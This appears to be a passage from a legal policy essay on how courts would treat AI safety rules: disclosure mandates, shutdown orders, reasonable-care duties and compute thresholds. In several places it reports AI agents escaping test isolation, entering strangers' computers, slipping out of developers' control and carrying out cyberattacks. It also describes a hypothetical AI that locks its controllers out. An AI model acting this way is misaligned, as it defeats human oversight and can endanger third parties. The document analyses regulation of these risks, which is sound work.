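Both courts allowed regulators to act before anyone had died, but not on guesswork. When the evidence was incomplete, Stevens required the agency to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, while the European court let the Council act on a serious assessment that found credible signs of danger, even though experts disagreed.

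Suppose an American regulator estimates that a type of AI agent has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of disabling enough hospitals and power stations to kill a million people. That averages 100 deaths a year, or a risk of one in 3.4 million for each of 340 million Americans. The risk to each person is far lower than the benzene worker's one in 90,000, but the expected deaths are 300 times the industry's estimate of one benzene death every three years. Stevens used the odds for each person in his examples, and those odds understate a danger that could kill very many people at once. A statute on AI should therefore let the regulator count total expected harm.

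Defending the one-in-10,000 estimate would be harder. OSHA had to extrapolate down from heavily exposed workers to lightly exposed ones, while an AI regulator has to extrapolate up from agents that copied data to agents that could kill. Expert estimates would help if the experts gave reasons that others could check, but public alarm would not. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. Congress may respond to that fear, but an agency cannot use it as a finding.

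The same regulator would have a better chance under *Pfizer*. Evidence from tests in which agents break out of isolation is a little like the evidence of resistant bacteria in farm animals, because researchers have seen the mechanism but must infer the harm to people. A regulator with only a theory about future models would probably fail in both courts.

### Making companies publish

A law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech, so the First Amendment limits disclosure laws as well as damages awards against chatbot makers. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three levels of review:

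| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | That the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |

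Most disclosure laws pass the first test, but few pass the third. Since 2018, courts have been excluding more disclosures from the lenient category, including warnings about chemicals whose dangers scientists dispute.

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, issued a preliminary ruling on two of the state's climate laws. It let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court treated the risk reports as predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

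SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and predictions. A report that somebody stole a model's weights states a fact about the developer's business, and a published safety framework describes the company's own policy, so both requirements are fairly safe from legal challenge. The summary of catastrophic risk assessments is the most vulnerable part, because it resembles the climate-risk reports. California can reply that the summary concerns a product the company sells, whereas the climate reports dealt with the weather, future legislation and other people's lawsuits. Sending the summary only to the state might not protect the requirement. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a law requiring online services to assess risks to children, even though those reports went to the attorney general on request and not to the public.

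A ruling on AI itself may come soon. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, but he applied the middle test and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. xAI also argues that AB 2013 exposes trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). SB 53 reduces that problem by letting developers redact trade secrets.

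Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. A safety law could require developers to publish how often an agent left its test environment and how long staff took to notice. Those figures would also be more useful to a regulator than a statement that the company considers its risks acceptable.

### Three clauses compared

The table tests three common types of clause in their simplest form, assuming that each applies only to future conduct.

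| Requirement | A minister may shut down any "dangerous" model | Developers must take "reasonable" precautions against catastrophe | Duties begin at a set amount of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear terms | Weak | Adequate for civil penalties, weak for crimes | Strong |
| Authority | Strong if the statute is explicit | Strong | Strong |
| Evidence | Weak without written findings | Good for known hazards | Weak, as compute is only a proxy |
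| Proportion | Weak if total shutdown is the only option | Good, since the duty varies with the risk | Good for reports, poor for bans |
| Equal treatment | Weak if the order names one company | Strong | Adequate |
| Hearing and review | Weak without a quick appeal | Strong if a court decides | Good if the company can contest its status |

### A ministerial order to shut down a model

In 2009 the UK Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013 because the Treasury could not justify singling out one bank when others posed the same kind of risk, and had not let the bank respond beforehand. A minister who shut down one developer's model while its rivals sold equally capable ones would face the same objections.

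The United States has already produced a similar effect without a shutdown law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, because Anthropic could not verify nationality at scale. It summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over such models and no coherent standard for using it. Cutting off Americans also looks disproportionate if the worry was about foreigners. The order is harder to challenge because the export-control statute exempts such decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

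Newer proposals describe the power more explicitly but are no clearer about when officials may use it. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would meet either standard.

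The US Constitution sometimes lets the government issue an order without first holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop a surface mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The law gave inspectors specific criteria, and a mine operator could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. By contrast, Justice Stevens noted that Congress refused to let the labour secretary unilaterally shut down a plant over an imminent danger, so the secretary has to ask a judge.

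Both approaches could work for AI. Officials need the power to act at once when an agent is loose on other people's networks, but they usually have time to ask a judge first about a model that has been on sale for months. A sound clause would list observable triggers, such as an agent entering outside systems or continuing to run after a stop command. Officials would start with the narrowest effective order, such as suspending one feature or one test. They would publish written findings and give any secret evidence to the judge, and the order would expire after perhaps 14 days unless a court extended it.

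An order must also be able to achieve its purpose. The British government rejected a kill switch in September, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a good objection to cutting off access to a foreign chatbot, but not to stopping an agent running in a British data centre. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has already locked its human controllers out of its servers. No order to the company would help by then, which is another reason to act on early escapes.

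### A duty to take reasonable precautions

Negligence law has long relied on the word "reasonable", so a civil duty that uses it is unlikely to be void for vagueness. But juries know far less about training an AI model carefully than about driving carefully. A developer could follow the best advice available and still learn at trial that the jury expected something else.

Workplace law offers a way to narrow the duty. In addition to specific standards, OSHA enforces a general duty on employers to protect workers from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA fined SeaWorld after a killer whale killed a trainer at its Florida park in 2010. The company argued that the general duty had not given it fair notice of what to do. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in *SeaWorld v. Perez* (2014) because earlier incidents and the company's own safety rules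 showed that it knew about the danger.

An AI statute could limit the duty to hazards that the developer or its industry already recognises. After the break-ins of 2026, no large developer could plausibly claim to be unaware that agents had left a test. A regulator could publish accepted methods of isolation and monitoring, and treat a company that followed them as having met the duty. Prison sentences should require proof that the defendant knew of the risk and disregarded it. This approach does little about dangers nobody has recognised yet.

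### A threshold set by training compute

A developer can tell in advance whether training a model will take more than 10²⁶ operations, so compute is a clear legal test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the burden is light, because only a few companies can do training runs this large, and they do so only once or twice a year. Equal treatment is not a serious obstacle either, because American courts let legislatures draw rough lines in economic laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that any threshold imposes a sharp boundary on risks that vary continuously.

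Compute thresholds are difficult to rely on because the link between compute and danger changes over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, or sixteenfold in two years at that rate. Developers are also using compute more efficiently. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, and a model with that ability would fall below California's threshold. Other models would cross the threshold despite being far behind the best.

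Regulators also depend on developers' self-reported figures, and a developer can stay below a training compute threshold by training a small model on a larger one's answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds don't count the compute a model uses when it runs, though using more compute then can make it more capable. The paper still considers a training threshold useful as a first screen.

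Compute is a sound basis for deciding who must test a model and report the results, but a poor basis for banning one. The EU's threshold creates a presumption that developers can try to rebut, and the Commission can change the number. Under SB 53, a state agency recommends changes to the legislature, which is slower but leaves the decision to elected members. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that an expert panel regularly revise the limit based on tests of what models can do. A sunset date would also prompt review, because the threshold would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

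### The SB 1047 veto and the events of 2026

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, resembled all three clauses. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms, and to be able to shut a model down completely.

Newsom objected mainly to the threshold. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting (The Verge Today's *California AI safety bill 1047 vetoed Gavin Newsom*). He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. That was close to asking for the kind of finding Stevens had required of OSHA, although a legislature doesn't legally need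 one. The experts he then consulted produced the California report, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ figure but mostly imposes reporting duties. By November 2026 he was recommending mandatory safety standards and emergency shutdown powers.

Some dangers that were predictions at the time of the veto have since happened:

| Danger | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents leaving a test and entering strangers' computers | Observed at several companies |
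| Developers losing control of agents for a time | More than 80 cases, by OpenAI's account |
| AI doing most of the work in a cyberattack | Observed in the 2025 espionage campaign |
| A chatbot contributing to a killing | Alleged in lawsuits, with no verdict |
| An agent killing people through a cyberattack | No known case |
| AI help leading to a weapon of mass destruction | No known case |
| A model that nobody can shut down | No known case |

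On this evidence, a regulator could probably justify rules on isolating agents, monitoring them and reporting their escapes, even under Stevens's test, because the hazard has occurred repeatedly and these measures would reduce it. The case for rules about weapons would depend more on confidential tests, which a court could examine in private. The danger of a model that nobody can shut down is inferred from much smaller failures. Congress could legislate against that danger and EU institutions might be able to, but an American agency applying the *Benzene* standard would struggle to justify a rule.

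### Acting before proof

Critics of precautionary rules worry most about official discretion. R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* observes that SB 1047 at least went through hearings, amendments and votes, whereas Newsom's 2026 executive order on AI leaves officials to define its ambiguous terms. Discretion also invites favouritism and retaliation, and critics can cite the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic, which a judge temporarily blocked in March (The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026)).

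Critics also fear capture, in which an industry controls its regulator. Large developers have the staff to help write technical standards, and they can afford costs that would put a small rival out of business. OpenAI's support for the failed Illinois immunity bill shows this worry is realistic. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in *Benzene* that "perfect safety is a chimera", and rules based on speculation can themselves do harm by delaying medicines or security tools that would have saved lives.

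Defenders reply that waiting for proof works only when people can repair the damage and learn from it. OSHA corrected its mistake in 1987, though too late for the workers who had already fallen ill, and nobody could correct a mistake about a pandemic weapon in the same way. Evidence about rare catastrophes will also always be thin beforehand, because rare events leave few past cases to study.

The argument from irreversible harm is strongest for measures that are easy to reverse. An unnecessary two-week suspension of a test delays the developer, but failing to suspend a dangerous test may let the agents reach a hospital. The argument is weaker for a permanent ban or a licence that takes years to obtain, since the benefits people lose may also be impossible to recover. Legislators could therefore require more evidence for longer restrictions, so that a credible warning would justify a short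 pause but only a published finding of significant risk would justify keeping a model off the market.
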